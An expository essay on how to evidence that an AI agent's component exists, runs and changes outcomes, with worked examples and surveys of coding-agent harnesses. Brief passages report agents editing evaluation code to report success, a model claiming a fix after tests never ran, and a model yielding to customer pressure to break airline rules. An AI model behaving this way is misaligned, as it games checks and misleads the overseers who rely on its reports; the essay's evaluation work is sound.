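# Evidence that a component of an AI agent exists, that it ran, and that it changed the outcome

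## Three different claims about a part of an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result until it stops. A language model on its own only produces text, so ordinary software has to open files, run programs and store notes for it. This software is called the harness, or the scaffold in some papers. It assembles the model's input, executes the commands the model outputs, and keeps whatever later steps need. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The model outputs a request to read a file, and the harness reads the file and adds its contents to the model's next input. The model then outputs an edit, and the harness applies it, runs the tests and returns the errors. After several rounds, the agent has produced a patch, which is a finished set of changes to the code.

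A component is any part of this system that someone can name and alter separately. A memory store keeps notes between sessions. A planner makes the model write out its steps before it acts. A skill file holds instructions that the model can open when a particular kind of job comes up. In a reviewing step, a second model, or the same model with a fresh input, checks the work before the agent submits it. Components range from substantial programs to a paragraph of text in the model's input.

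"The agent has a reviewer", "the reviewer checks the agent's work" and "the reviewer makes the work better" are three separate claims, and good evidence for one can leave the other two unsettled. People who assess agents often find such a part and conclude that it works.

### Runs, traces and outcomes

A run is one attempt by the agent at one task. Its trace is the stored record of the model's outputs, the tool calls, the results and the errors. The outcome is the state of the world at the end of the run, or the grade that a test assigns to that state.

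It is easy to mistake a trace for an outcome, because the last thing in a trace is usually the agent's own account of what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates the difference with a flight booking. The agent may close with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. (The guide's words for run and trace are "trial" and "transcript". It also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate software that sets the tasks and grades the results, which is not the harness meant here.)

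The gap can be large. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a technical review of the systems around coding models, gives figures from 1,750 runs covering 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted work in all of its runs, so counting submissions in the traces would have given it a score of 100%. An independent check accepted 44% of that work.

### Existence, operation, effect

An existence claim is a claim that a component is present in a stated version and configuration of the system. Both matter because a reviewing step, for example, may be in last month's release but not in this one, or may be in the source code but disabled by default. The usual evidence is an implementation review, in which someone inspects the documentation, source code and settings without running anything.

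The operation claim is that the component executed in stated runs. The usual evidence is traces, most often summarized as the invocation rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent calls a component available to it. An operation claim is hard to use if it doesn't specify the runs, because "the planner runs" could mean that it runs on every task or that someone saw it run once.

An effect claim is that outcomes would have been different without the component, either on average over many runs or in one particular run. A trace records only what happened, so it can't show what would have happened otherwise. The usual evidence is an experiment, most simply an ablation, in which the experimenter removes or disables the component and compares outcomes.

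A good outcome does not show that a component had an effect, even if the component clearly ran. In a guide, Anthropic sketches a test in which a coding agent has to close a security hole that lets people log in with an empty password. The agent passes if the login rejects empty and missing passwords, the security log records the blocked attempt, and the trace shows that the agent read the relevant files, made an edit and ran the tests. A pass is evidence that the hole is closed and that the test-running tool executed. It does not show whether the tool helped close the hole, because a capable model might have written the same fix without it. The guide advises against grading agents on a fixed sequence of tool calls because they regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not anticipate.

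A claim about a component's effect also requires that only that component changed. The same guide gives an example in which this wasn't the case. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published computational results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader was rejecting 96.12 where the answer key had 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After the team fixed the bugs and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Because the team made both changes between the two scores, the scores can't show how much of the 53-point gain came from the harness.

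Jarmak reviewed 164 scholarly works and about 150 practitioner, benchmark and system records, and concluded that improvements measured at one layer of an agent system often fail to reach the end-to-end result. This is a pattern across mixed evidence, and the review doesn't measure how frequently it occurs. Jarmak describes the review as structured but not exhaustive, and says the strength of the evidence varies by topic. The evidence is still strong enough that we shouldn't assume a component helps just because it runs.

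### Older versions of the same distinction

The distinction is older than AI agents. In Special Publication 800-53A, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the procedures federal agencies use to assess their security controls, the safeguards that protect an information system. Its fourth revision, NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2014), defines the overall effectiveness of controls as the extent to which they are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". These three criteria are close to existence, operation and effect, though "implemented correctly" requires more than existence. NIST (2004) had already used the formula in a bulletin on certifying federal systems. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations*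 (2021), which announced the draft of the current fifth revision (NIST, 2022), repeats the three criteria and warns that control assessments "are not about checklists".

Financial auditors draw a similar distinction between the design of a control and its operation. Under *AS 2201*, a standard from PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, a test of design checks whether a control would prevent or detect errors if people operated it as prescribed. A test of operating effectiveness checks whether the control is operating as designed. PCAOB's *AS 2601* applies this distinction to outside service providers. One type of report covers a provider's controls, their design, and whether they were in place on a specific date, and *AS 2601* says that such a report is "not intended to provide any evidence of the operating effectiveness" of those controls. The other type adds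 tests of operation over a period. SOC 2 reports, which accountants write for software buyers about a provider's handling of matters such as security and privacy, come in the same two types. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2017), a Type 1 report covers the description of the system and the suitability of the design, and a Type 2 report adds operating effectiveness. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a Type 2 report must include the auditor's tests and their results. The parallel with agents does not extend to the claim that a component changed the outcome. PCAOB's listed procedures for testing operation are inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance of the control, and none of them involves removing the control to see what changes. Auditors can often manage without that step because the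 link from a control to its result is fairly tight. For example, if a bank refuses every payment that lacks a second signature, no payment goes out with only one. A reviewer's comment to a language model does not constrain what the model does next in this way.

### A reviewing step on 200 tasks

An invented example shows how to count the difference. A team has a coding agent and 200 bug-fixing tasks, 100 easy and 100 hard, each with tests that grade the final patch as a success or a failure. The team adds a review step. Before the agent hands in a patch, its own model chooses whether to send the patch to a second model, which returns either comments or nothing. The agent can then revise the patch or leave it alone.

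The team runs the agent once on each of the 200 tasks. The agent calls the reviewing step on 100 of them, 20 easy and 80 hard. The reviewer returns comments on 60 of those 100, and the patch changes afterwards in 30 of the 60. The team then switches the reviewing step off, runs the same 200 tasks again and compares the grades task by task. The agent succeeds only with the step on 12 tasks and only without it on 4. The other 184 tasks get the same grade both times.

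| Finding | Where it comes from | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewing step is present and switched on | Source code and settings | Existence |
| 100 calls: 20 on easy tasks, 80 on hard | Traces, matched with the task list | Operation |
| 60 reviews with comments | Traces | Operation |
| 30 patches that changed after comments | Traces, if the harness saved the patch before and after | Operation |
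| 12 failures turned into successes, 4 successes into failures | Comparison with the same tasks without the step | Effect |

The code shows that the agent can call the reviewer, what the reviewer receives, and where its comments go, but it doesn't provide any of the numbers below the first row. If the harness forced a review of every patch, a reader of the code could also predict 200 calls, barring crashes. Here the model decides whether to request a review, so nobody can work out from the code how often it will.

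The traces supply the middle three rows. The agent invoked the review in 100 of 200 runs (50%), with a rate of 20% on easy tasks and 80% on hard ones. Comments came back in 60 of the 100 reviews (60%), and patches changed in 30 of the 200 runs (15%). These figures reliably describe how the review operated, but they are easy to overread. The 60 reviews with comments are not necessarily "60 problems caught", since a comment may be wrong or trivial. The 30 changed patches are not necessarily "30 improvements", since a change can break working code. Even "30 patches changed because of the review" goes a little beyond the traces, since the agent might have revised some of those patches anyway.

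The effect needs the comparison. On average, the reviewing step raised the success rate by

(12 − 4) / 200 = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. The total number of successes drops out of this sum, so the step could have taken the agent from 100 successes to 108 or from 150 to 158.

The traces limit what the effect could have been. Assume for simplicity that the two runs on each task are identical except for whatever the review causes. Then a grade can differ only where the patch changed, so all 16 differing grades are among the 30 changed patches, and the other 14 changes made no difference to the grade. Before running the comparison, the team could therefore have worked out that the effect was between a loss of 30 tasks and a gain of 30, or −15 to +15 percentage points, but not whether the step helps or harms. In practice, a model's outputs also vary from one run to the next, which is why Anthropic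 recommends several runs per task. A real team would have to repeat both versions before attributing all 16 differences to the reviewer.

Comparing the success rates of the 100 reviewed runs and the 100 unreviewed runs would be misleading here, although it needs no second set of runs. Of the reviewed tasks, 80 are hard, compared with only 20 of the unreviewed ones. Hard tasks are more likely both to be reviewed and to fail, which statisticians call confounding. The reviewer could therefore look harmful while adding 8 successes overall.

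The average also doesn't show how many tasks the reviewer spoiled, which a team deciding whether to keep the step would want to know. This reviewer rescued 12 tasks and spoiled 4, but one that rescued 8 and spoiled none would have the same 4-point effect. In the 4 spoiled tasks, the agent would have submitted a working patch without the review.

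## What documentation and source code can establish

An implementation review can settle whether a component exists. Occasionally it can also rule out an effect on the outcome, if the code gives the component no way to influence it. People use "it exists" to describe several different situations, so an assessor has to know which one the evidence supports.

### Five grades of existence

A component may be described in the documentation but missing from the source code. It may be in the source code but unreachable from the program's entry point (where the program starts when launched). It may also be reachable but off by default, or on by default but absent from the version people use.

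MASAI, a research system that divides bug fixing among specialized sub-agents, has a published description but no public source code. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the code of coding agents but excludes MASAI because its repository contained only a README file with a link to the MASAI paper. Outsiders therefore have no code to check the description against. This isn't evidence that the sub-agents don't exist, since MASAI's developers presumably have the code.

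A component can also be present in the source code but unreachable. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in Mistral Vibe, the coding agent of the French company Mistral. Its source contains a "chat" profile, a named set of rules for how the agent behaves. Only the layer that connects Mistral Vibe to code editors registers this profile, so users can reach it from an editor but not from the terminal. Anyone who claims that a component is reachable or unreachable therefore has to specify the entry point.

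Many reachable components are off by default. SWE-agent, an agent from researchers at Princeton and Carnegie Mellon, has 35 tools in its source, but Rombaut found that its default configuration loads three. OpenHands has code for sending different requests to different models, but it uses a single model by default. Hermes, from Nous Research, has code that warns the model after two identical failed tool calls and halts the agent after eight, but according to Barbaste and colleagues, the halt is disabled by default. With those settings, Hermes only adds warnings to the tool results, so someone who read only the detection code would wrongly conclude that it stops a stuck agent.

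The default value of a numeric setting can turn a feature off. OpenHands can execute several tool calls in parallel, but the default limit on simultaneous calls is one. OpenCode, another open-source agent, can cap the number of steps in a run, but the default cap is infinity. Both features are present and no setting is labeled "disabled", but neither feature has any effect until someone changes the value.

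Finally, the code that someone read may differ from the version that people use. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Barbaste and colleagues worked from a copy of the source from March 2026, but by July Anthropic was shipping version 2.1.206. They warn that the two may differ, so a default they found in the source may have changed since March. OpenAI's Codex can change even without a new release, because OpenAI sends the prompts, reasoning settings and tool modes for each model from its own servers. Two people who start identical copies of Codex a week apart could therefore be running agents that behave differently.

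A component can meet a higher grade without meeting every lower one, because a company can ship a component it never documents, and a user can switch on one that is off by default.

### Why read code when there are benchmark scores?

Rombaut began with 22 candidate agents and kept the 13 that were made for software work, had public and readable code, and were not near-copies of other agents on the list. He studied each agent at one commit, a saved version of its code, because several of the projects were changing during the study. For each agent, he traced the main loop from its start and filled in the same template, with separate entries for what the code does, how he classified it, and the file and line where a reader can check. The results cover 12 dimensions, including who decides the next step, which tools the model can call, how the harness shortens a history that has grown too long,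 and whether anything survives from one session to the next.

He gives two reasons for doing this. The first is that the usual labels are too coarse to show what is in an agent. All 13 agents qualify as "tool-using", "memory-augmented" and "planning", the categories that surveys of agents tend to use. But Moatless Tools explores a tree of possible actions and scores the branches, as game-playing programs do, while mini-swe-agent runs a simple loop with a single tool. The number of tools the model can call ranges from 0 to 37.

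SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, consists of real bug reports from public software projects. Each score measures a whole system, and the systems differ in far more than their harness. Developers have submitted agents with different models, iteration limits and spending caps. Codex uses four models for different jobs, and SWE-agent can switch models between attempts at the same task. An agent that writes 40 mediocre patches and picks the best one may outscore an agent that writes a single good patch. Some of the bug reports also contain the solution. Any of these could explain why one agent scores five points higher than another.

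This convincingly explains what a leaderboard can't show. Rombaut also writes that isolating the harness's contribution takes architectural analysis, "not additional benchmark runs". That goes too far if it means that analysis can replace running the agents. Analysis shows how two agents differ, but measuring the effect of one difference still requires holding the others fixed and running both, which Rombaut himself proposes as the next step. He doesn't claim that any design leads to more success, and he describes his results as about what the agents are capable of, rather than what they do when they run.

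Rombaut used language models to find his way around unfamiliar code and checked their observations against the source. He later rechecked 296 of his claims, confirming 267, correcting 19 (mostly line numbers that had shifted), and leaving 10 unchanged as minor simplifications. That is a good result, but he was checking his own work, and a second reader might have classified some agents differently. The file and line references probably matter more than the 90% confirmation rate, because readers can use them to check any claim themselves.

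### Eleven systems, and some disagreements

Barbaste and colleagues cover eleven systems, including the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and compare seven subsystems in each, such as the loop, the tools, the memory and the safety controls. They had already read eight of the eleven in April 2026 and kept those copies, so they could compare the same products three months apart.

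The most striking findings are that, in roughly four million lines of code, none of the eleven agents imports a general-purpose agent framework such as LangChain, and none searches code using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for the meaning of a text. Source code is good evidence of such absences, because a program that uses a library normally has to name it somewhere. But these findings apply only to the code searched in these eleven products, not to coding agents in general. In Rombaut's set, Prometheus runs on LangGraph, a framework from the makers of LangChain, and Moatless Tools searches code through an embedding index.

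The two studies also differ on Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the terminal. Rombaut lists it among the agents that execute commands directly on the user's machine with no isolation. Barbaste and colleagues list it as having a native sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) on three operating systems. Either study could be mistaken, but they could also both be right, because they cover different versions and one may have recorded the default behavior while the other recorded what is available. The claim "Gemini CLI has a sandbox" is too vague to check against both studies because it doesn't specify the version or whether the sandbox is on by default.

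Barbaste and colleagues compared the April and July copies and report that rules about how an agent behaves are moving out of the prompt text and into configuration. This makes source code somewhat weaker evidence, because a rule in a prompt file is the same for everyone who runs that version, while a configured rule depends on the user, the employer or the vendor's server. For a configured rule, the source shows only the possible values and perhaps the default.

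### An inventory with a column for "unknown"

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of whether components exist. It covers ten security mechanisms in 40 coding harnesses, 27 of which it classes as open-source and 13 as closed-source. The mechanisms include blocking network access, allowing only listed commands, a read-only mode, audit logging, and filters that look for planted instructions in the text an agent reads. The study gives each of the 400 combinations of harness and mechanism one of five ratings.

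| Rating | Meaning | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Default-enforced | On by default, and no public setting turns it off | 32 |
| Configurable-off | On by default, and one public setting turns it off | 64 |
| Opt-in | Present, but off until the user turns it on | 109 |
| Absent | The evidence confirms that the product lacks it | 83 |
| Unknown | The evidence is too thin or too contradictory to decide | 112 |

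The top three rows add up to 205 confirmed mechanisms, of which 109 (53%) are opt-in. One of the ten mechanisms counted is auto-approve, a mode in which the agent skips some or all requests for the user's permission. Auto-approve removes a protection, so off is the safer default, and 26 of the 30 products known to have it leave it off. Excluding auto-approve, 83 of 175 protections (47%) are off by default.

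The averages also hide large differences between mechanisms. Of 31 confirmed read-only modes, 30 are opt-in, as expected for coding agents that have to edit files, whereas 20 of 22 confirmed audit logs are on by default. Zhu and colleagues then ran agents with nine of the mechanisms switched on and off, and found that the effects varied by mechanism, product and task.

Their rule for assigning a rating is a short series of questions, and the rater stops at the first one that gives an answer:

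1. Is the evidence sufficient to determine whether the product has the mechanism and whether it is on by default? If not, the rating is "unknown".
2. Does the product have the mechanism? If not, "absent".
3. Is it on by default, meaning after a clean installation with no changes? If not, "opt-in".
4. Can an ordinary user turn it off with one documented setting? If so, "configurable-off", and otherwise "default-enforced".

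Raters answer the question about evidence first so that they can't answer "absent" merely because they found nothing, an inference the instructions also forbid. If the documentation and the code contradict each other, raters are to answer "unknown" rather than pick the more plausible side. Statements about SOC reports, which the previous section described, count as proof of a mechanism only if the text points to a concrete control in the running program.

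The opening question covers a mechanism's default state as well as its existence, so a rater who is sure the mechanism exists but can't tell whether it is on by default has to answer "unknown". Some of the 112 undecided cells may therefore belong to mechanisms that clearly exist.

The share of cells that contain a mechanism is 51% if all 112 unknowns are counted as absent and 79% if they are all counted as present. The evidence supports that range but no single number inside it, so the unknowns should not simply be counted as absent. The range is wider for filters against planted instructions, because the assessors confirmed a filter in 4 products, ruled one out in 13 and could not decide on 23. The share of products with such a filter could be from 10% to 68%.

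Unknowns are also more common for closed-source products, where they make up 69 of the 130 cells (53%), compared with 43 of 270 (16%) for open-source products. Counting unknowns as absent would cap the share of mechanisms present at 47% for closed-source products and 84% for open-source ones, so the comparison would mostly measure how much the assessors could see. Dropping the unknowns could also bias the comparison, because vendors are probably more likely to document a mechanism they have than to announce one they lack.

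The 288 decided cells should be treated with some caution. Two people and three language models rated each cell independently. A rating shared by at least three of them became the result, which settled 382 cells, and the two people resolved the other 18 in discussion with a third person. The language models had to cite the file and lines behind each decided rating, and a program checked the citations. When both people gave a decided rating, they agreed closely, scoring 0.911 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But both did so for only 192 of the 400 cells, so one or both of them had marked at least 96 of the decided cells unknown. The agreement score leaves out disagreement about whether there was enough evidence to decide.

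### What outsiders can't read

For a closed-source product, the assessor has only the documentation, the program's help text and anything else the vendor publishes. These are often enough to confirm that a mechanism exists, since a documented setting with a stated default is decent evidence, but they are rarely enough to rule one out. All 13 closed-source products were rated "unknown" for filters against planted instructions, because a vendor that doesn't mention such a filter may have good reason not to advertise it or may not have one, and the assessor can't tell which from outside.

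The line between open and closed source is blurry. Zhu and colleagues counted Claude Code as open-source because someone had recovered an unofficial copy of version 2.1.88 from a published package, while Rombaut excluded it because Anthropic had released no source for its core. An open-source label also doesn't guarantee evidence about an agent's mechanisms. All five raters answered "unknown" on nine of the ten mechanisms for PearAI, a code editor in the open-source group, which accounts for 9 of that group's 43 unknowns.

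Vendors could fix much of this without publishing their code. Zhu and colleagues recommend that vendors state, for each version, whether a mechanism is present, whether it is on by default, how a user can change that, and which operations it covers. They also want the program to display the settings in force so that users can check what they are running. This would help vendors' own staff too. Anthropic reported in a July 2026 post that in some of its cybersecurity evaluations, staff had assumed the network was isolated, but the isolation was misconfigured.

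### When code can rule out an effect

Source code mostly shows what an agent could do. It can't establish that a component affected the result, but it can rule out an effect through the code if no path there leads from the component to the result.

If the harness wrote the comments from the previous section's reviewing step to a log file and never added them to the agent's input, they could not have changed any patch. This would be true even if the traces showed 100 reviews and 60 sets of comments. Reading the code would establish that the comments had no effect, whereas an experiment with 200 tasks could only show that the effect was probably small.

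A component that cannot affect the outcome by one path may still affect it by another. Agentless, one of the agents that Rombaut examined, has a mode in which the model calls a tool to edit files. The harness answers every call with the same text, "File is successfully edited", whatever the model requested. The code alone shows that the model cannot learn from this reply whether an edit worked. But the tool still determines what ends up in the patch, because the harness collects the requested edits and applies them later.

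A proof of this kind needs the complete source and has to account for connections other than function calls. Agentless consists of ten separate scripts that pass their results as files on disk. Someone who searched only for function calls would find no link between one script and the next, and might conclude that the early stages don't matter. Databases, environment variables and instructions from a vendor's server can link components in the same way.

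The source also has to be the right version, for the reasons Claude Code and Codex illustrate, and the component must have no callers outside that source. Mistral Vibe's chat profile looks unused to someone reading only the terminal program. Gemini CLI can launch an external program that supplies additional tools, and a reader of Gemini CLI's own code could not list those tools in advance. OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as its engine, so each of those programs has at least one entry point that someone else wrote.

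A component whose output is never used can still affect the outcome, because it takes time and may cost money. Mistral Vibe, for example, can stop a session when it reaches a price limit, so if such a component makes its own model calls, it could end a run early and turn a success into a failure. To show from the source code that a component has no effect on the outcome, a reader also has to rule out effects through shared budgets.

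These conditions restrict the proof to a fairly small set of components. Almost everything of interest in an agent ends up in the model's input at some point, and reading the code can't show that the model ignores a piece of text once it is there. The code can still establish limits on what the agent does. The part of the agent AutoCodeRover that searches for the faulty code has eight tools, all read-only, so it can't break a file however badly it performs. The harness also limits it to 15 rounds of searching. To find out how many rounds it uses on a given task, someone has to run the agent and look at the traces.

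## What records of runs can establish

"The agent used the tool" can mean that the model generated a call to the tool, that a program started, or that the model received a result. A trace may show only one of these, so anyone claiming that a component ran should specify which they mean.

### From offer to result

In a coding agent with a tool that runs a project's tests, for example, six things have to happen before the model can act on a test result, and they leave different records.

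| Step | What happens | Record that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Offered | The harness puts the tool's name and description in the model's input | The stored input |
| Requested | The model outputs a call to the tool | The stored output |
| Started | The harness launches the test program | The operating system's record of new processes |
| Reached the intended code | The program gets as far as the chosen test and the code it tests | A record written from inside that test or function |
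| Completed | The test finishes | A result for that particular test |
| Received | The harness adds the result to the model's next input | The stored next input |

The list differs slightly for components that the harness runs automatically, because the model never requests them. What the model was offered can also be hard to reconstruct. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider may each supply part of what the model sees.

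At the start of a run, the harness shows the model only the name and description of each skill file. The body, which contains the instructions, loads only if the model selects the skill based on those two fields. Rewriting the body therefore can't make the model more likely to open it.

*Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for measuring how often coding agents open relevant skills. It counts a skill as invoked only when a tool call returns text from the skill's file to the agent or to a helper agent it started. A partial read counts, but a call that ends in an error doesn't. This rule is sensible because instructions that never reached the model can't have guided it, but a successful read doesn't show that the model followed the instructions.

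The event that shows the model opened a skill also depends on the harness. In Claude Code and OpenCode, the model normally opens a skill through a dedicated skill tool. In Codex and Pi (another open-source harness), it reads the skill's file with an ordinary file read or shell command. Someone who searched Codex traces only for calls to a skill tool would find none, even if the model had read many skills.

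### A test runner that never reached the test

Coding agents often check their work by running the code they just changed. If the change breaks something the test program needs, the program can start but crash before running any tests.

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a case from pytest, a widely used test program for Python. The bug concerned the mode of an object called EncodedFile. While editing the code, a Qwen model deleted the return value of a neighboring function. Pytest calls that function when it starts, so it crashed before running any of the selected tests. Gao therefore recorded the four checks as "unknown" rather than "fail".

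He then undid the two parts of the edit separately and ran the same checks again.

| Version of the code | Check for the bug | Three other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Fail | Pass |
| Official fix | Pass | Pass |
| The model's edit | Unknown | Unknown |
| The model's edit with the return value restored | Fail | Pass |
| The model's edit with only the old mode restored | Unknown | Unknown |

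Restoring the old mode made no difference to the crash, but restoring the return value let the tests run, so the deleted return value had stopped them. The tests then showed that the model hadn't fixed the original bug. A record that the agent ran pytest four times would be accurate, but readers couldn't learn either fact from it.

The Qwen model did not claim to have fixed the bug, but a Devstral model working on a different issue, in the web framework Django, claimed a fix after both test suites it requested had come back "unknown". Its edit used a name without importing it, in a function that the test runner calls before reaching the tests. Gao also describes a helper script that can report "all tests clean" when npm, the program it needs to run the tests, isn't installed.

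Even a record from inside the right function can mislead if several operations produce the same record. In another Django bug, the flush command, which should send out text that a program has been holding back, had no effect on one of Django's output objects. The official test writes some text, flushes, writes again, and then checks whether the underlying output has received a flush at any point. Qwen's patch made every write flush automatically but did not fix the flush command. The test passed because the writes had produced the flushes. Gao traced each flush to the line that caused it and found none from the flush command. When he cleared the record after a write and then gave the command, the check failed.

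These cases show that a test program can start without testing the intended code, but they don't show how often this happens. The main study covers 118 repair attempts by models from two families on 31 tasks, which Gao selected for their relevance to this kind of failure. The full archive of runs is still private, so outsiders can't yet check it.

An agent's own description of a check needs separate scrutiny. In another of Gao's experiments, models received complete or incomplete records of 16 checks and had to report the verdict, the facts behind it, and how much the check covered. Of the 128 assigned responses, 122 delivered a verdict, and all of those verdicts were correct. But 16 responses got facts wrong and another 11 claimed more than the record supported, leaving 95 that avoided both errors. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the agent's description is accurate.

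### What the agent reports and what the machine observes

Most traces come from the harness or from the framework the agent runs in. They record what passed through those programs, such as a request to run a command. Operating system records show processes starting, files changing and network connections opening. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, a tool for recording and connecting the two kinds of record, stress that neither can replace the other, because a command in a trace doesn't prove that the process ran, and the system's records don't show which agent, or which of its tool calls, was responsible for a process.

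Machine records have gaps too. ExecWeave's portable version takes snapshots of the running processes at regular intervals, so it can miss a process that starts and ends between two snapshots. Wong and Chen measured this by launching short processes 30 times at each setting. ExecWeave detected processes lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 runs when it took a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, and in none when it took one every 500 milliseconds.

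The reason is simple. If a process is shorter than the gap between snapshots and starts at a random moment, the chance of catching it is roughly

length of the process / time between snapshots.

With a gap of 500 milliseconds between checks, the expected detection rate for a 263-millisecond process is 53%, and ExecWeave detected 13 of 30 (43%). For a 16-millisecond process, the expected rate is 3%, or about one detection in 30 attempts, so detecting none would not be surprising. The exact rates depend on the machine, but a monitor's failure to detect a brief process is poor evidence that the process did not run.

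Missing records can also produce false matches. To connect a requested command with a process, ExecWeave searches a short time window for processes that fit the command. It makes the connection only if it finds exactly one, and otherwise leaves the match unresolved. Suppose two agents each start a Python program, and the monitor misses the first agent's program but catches the second's. ExecWeave then finds only one candidate and may attribute it to the first agent. Wong and Chen deliberately produced this kind of error in a test, and they label all connections made by this search as inferred and non-causal.

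On Linux, ExecWeave can record runs more thoroughly by following a program's requests to the operating system. But a record that a program opened a file still doesn't show how much of the file it read. Recording also takes time. The snapshot version lengthened three test workloads by a median of 62%, 85% and 409%. Delays that long could change the outcome of a run if the agent has a time limit.

If a component runs on someone else's server, the local trace can show that a request went out and an answer came back, but only the server's records can show whether the request reached the intended code.

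Finally, someone may have altered the trace. ExecWeave can store a list of file fingerprints that reveals later changes, but anyone able to edit both the trace and the list can make them match again. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on agent traces and related subjects and found little reporting of traces designed to expose tampering. The selection isn't exhaustive, so such traces may be more common than the review found. In incidents that Kirgis and colleagues collected, agents modified evaluation code to report success, so it is safer to store traces where the agent can't write.

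### Why evaluators should read traces anyway

Despite these problems, Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can credibly evaluate an agent without analyzing its traces, which they call logs. A benchmark usually reduces a run to pass or fail. People then infer from the score that the agent has a certain ability, that the ability will be useful in practice, and that the agent is safe to deploy. Any of these inferences can be wrong without affecting the score. An agent may pass by finding the answer online, or fail because a tool was missing. It may also do something dangerous while completing its task.

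Their main evidence comes from τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent plays an airline's customer service representative and a second model plays the customer. They examined results from 13 models and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline policy the agent had to follow. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had database or grading errors. The usual score is the share of tasks on which an agent would succeed five times out of five. Without the flawed tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

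Since the flawed tasks were exactly half of the set, we can work out the average score on them:

2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6%.

Agents almost never succeeded consistently on those tasks. But Kirgis and colleagues had started by looking for tasks with success rates below 5%, and removing such tasks raises the average whether or not they are flawed. The result therefore depends on whether the flaws are real. It is fairly convincing because they checked each flagged task by hand after language models had judged it, and later found that another team had independently reported many of the same problems.

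On 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. The traces also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in on these tasks, although their overall scores were similar.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not make it unnecessary to examine records of runs, because designers can't anticipate every shortcut an agent might find. This seems right for long and open-ended tasks. They also argue that outcomes are not all that matters, because a benchmark is supposed to predict behavior elsewhere, which depends on whether an agent would still succeed if conditions changed slightly.

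The strongest objection is that reading long traces requires language models as judges, and those judges make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues accept this, but argue that spotting a specific behavior in a text is much easier than carrying out the task. They recommend writing a precise rule for what counts as the behavior and comparing the judge's labels with human labels on traces that nobody used to develop the rule. The accuracy required depends on the purpose. An evaluator checking whether an agent ever deleted a database can tolerate false alarms, because a person can check the few hits. False alarms and misses both distort estimates of how common a behavior is.

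A reader of traces also needs to know the conditions of the run. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses traces to check whether an evaluation on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, worked as intended. It documents that the agents had a command line and a Python interpreter, and that nobody had explicitly told them this was a test. Without such notes, a reader couldn't tell whether an agent had ignored a tool or never had it.

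Traces are necessary for many claims about agents, including nearly all claims about which components ran. Kirgis and colleagues go further when they write that logs reveal "how and why" an agent achieved something. That is reasonable for "how", but "why" is in some tension with their own advice to avoid causal claims unless an experiment, or something close to one, supports them.

### Invocation rates

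A single trace can show that the agent called a component in that run. Finding out how often it does so requires repeated runs, because a model can make different choices given identical inputs.

Lee and colleagues plan to do this for skills in 20,400 trials. They will run two models in each of four harnesses on small programming tasks in a simple web server, starting each trial from a fresh copy. In one task, the server discards the headers of incoming requests and the agent has to make it read them. The agent has one matching skill, called "Request header reading", and three irrelevant ones. They will then vary the skill's name and description, the number of other skills (up to 139), the instructions to the agent, and the wording of the task. They fixed the comparisons before collecting the data. The published version contains only this plan and a small cost estimate, so it can't yet support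 any claim about how often agents invoke skills.

Agents may fail to invoke a skill when they should. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier test of 600 skills in which the researchers had to leave out 64 because the original descriptions didn't trigger invocation.

Misses matter more when a job needs several skills. If an agent invokes each of four skills with probability 0.6, and the four decisions are independent, it invokes all of them in

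0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13,

or 13% of runs. At 0.5 each, the figure is about 6%. The decisions may well not be independent, since a model that bothers to open one skill may be more inclined to open the rest. If the same 60% of runs included all four calls, the answer would be 60%. The individual rates alone can't settle this, so a team that needs all four skills should count the runs in which all four appear.

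An observed rate also needs a margin of error. Before the main trials, Lee and colleagues require Claude Code with the model Sonnet 5.5 to invoke each relevant skill in 60 trials out of 60. If the true rate were 95%, a perfect result would be unlikely:

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046.

If the agent's true rate of invoking the skill were 95%, the chance of it doing so in 60 out of 60 runs would be below 5%, and any lower rate would make that result even less likely. The 95% lower confidence bound on the true rate is therefore just above 95%. This doesn't show that the agent always invokes the skill. A result of 10 out of 10 is much weaker evidence, with a lower bound of only about 74%.

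Most conditions in the plan have ten trials per task, model and harness. With ten trials on each side, a fall from nine invocations to six would not be statistically significant. Failing to find a difference would therefore be weak evidence that none exists, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

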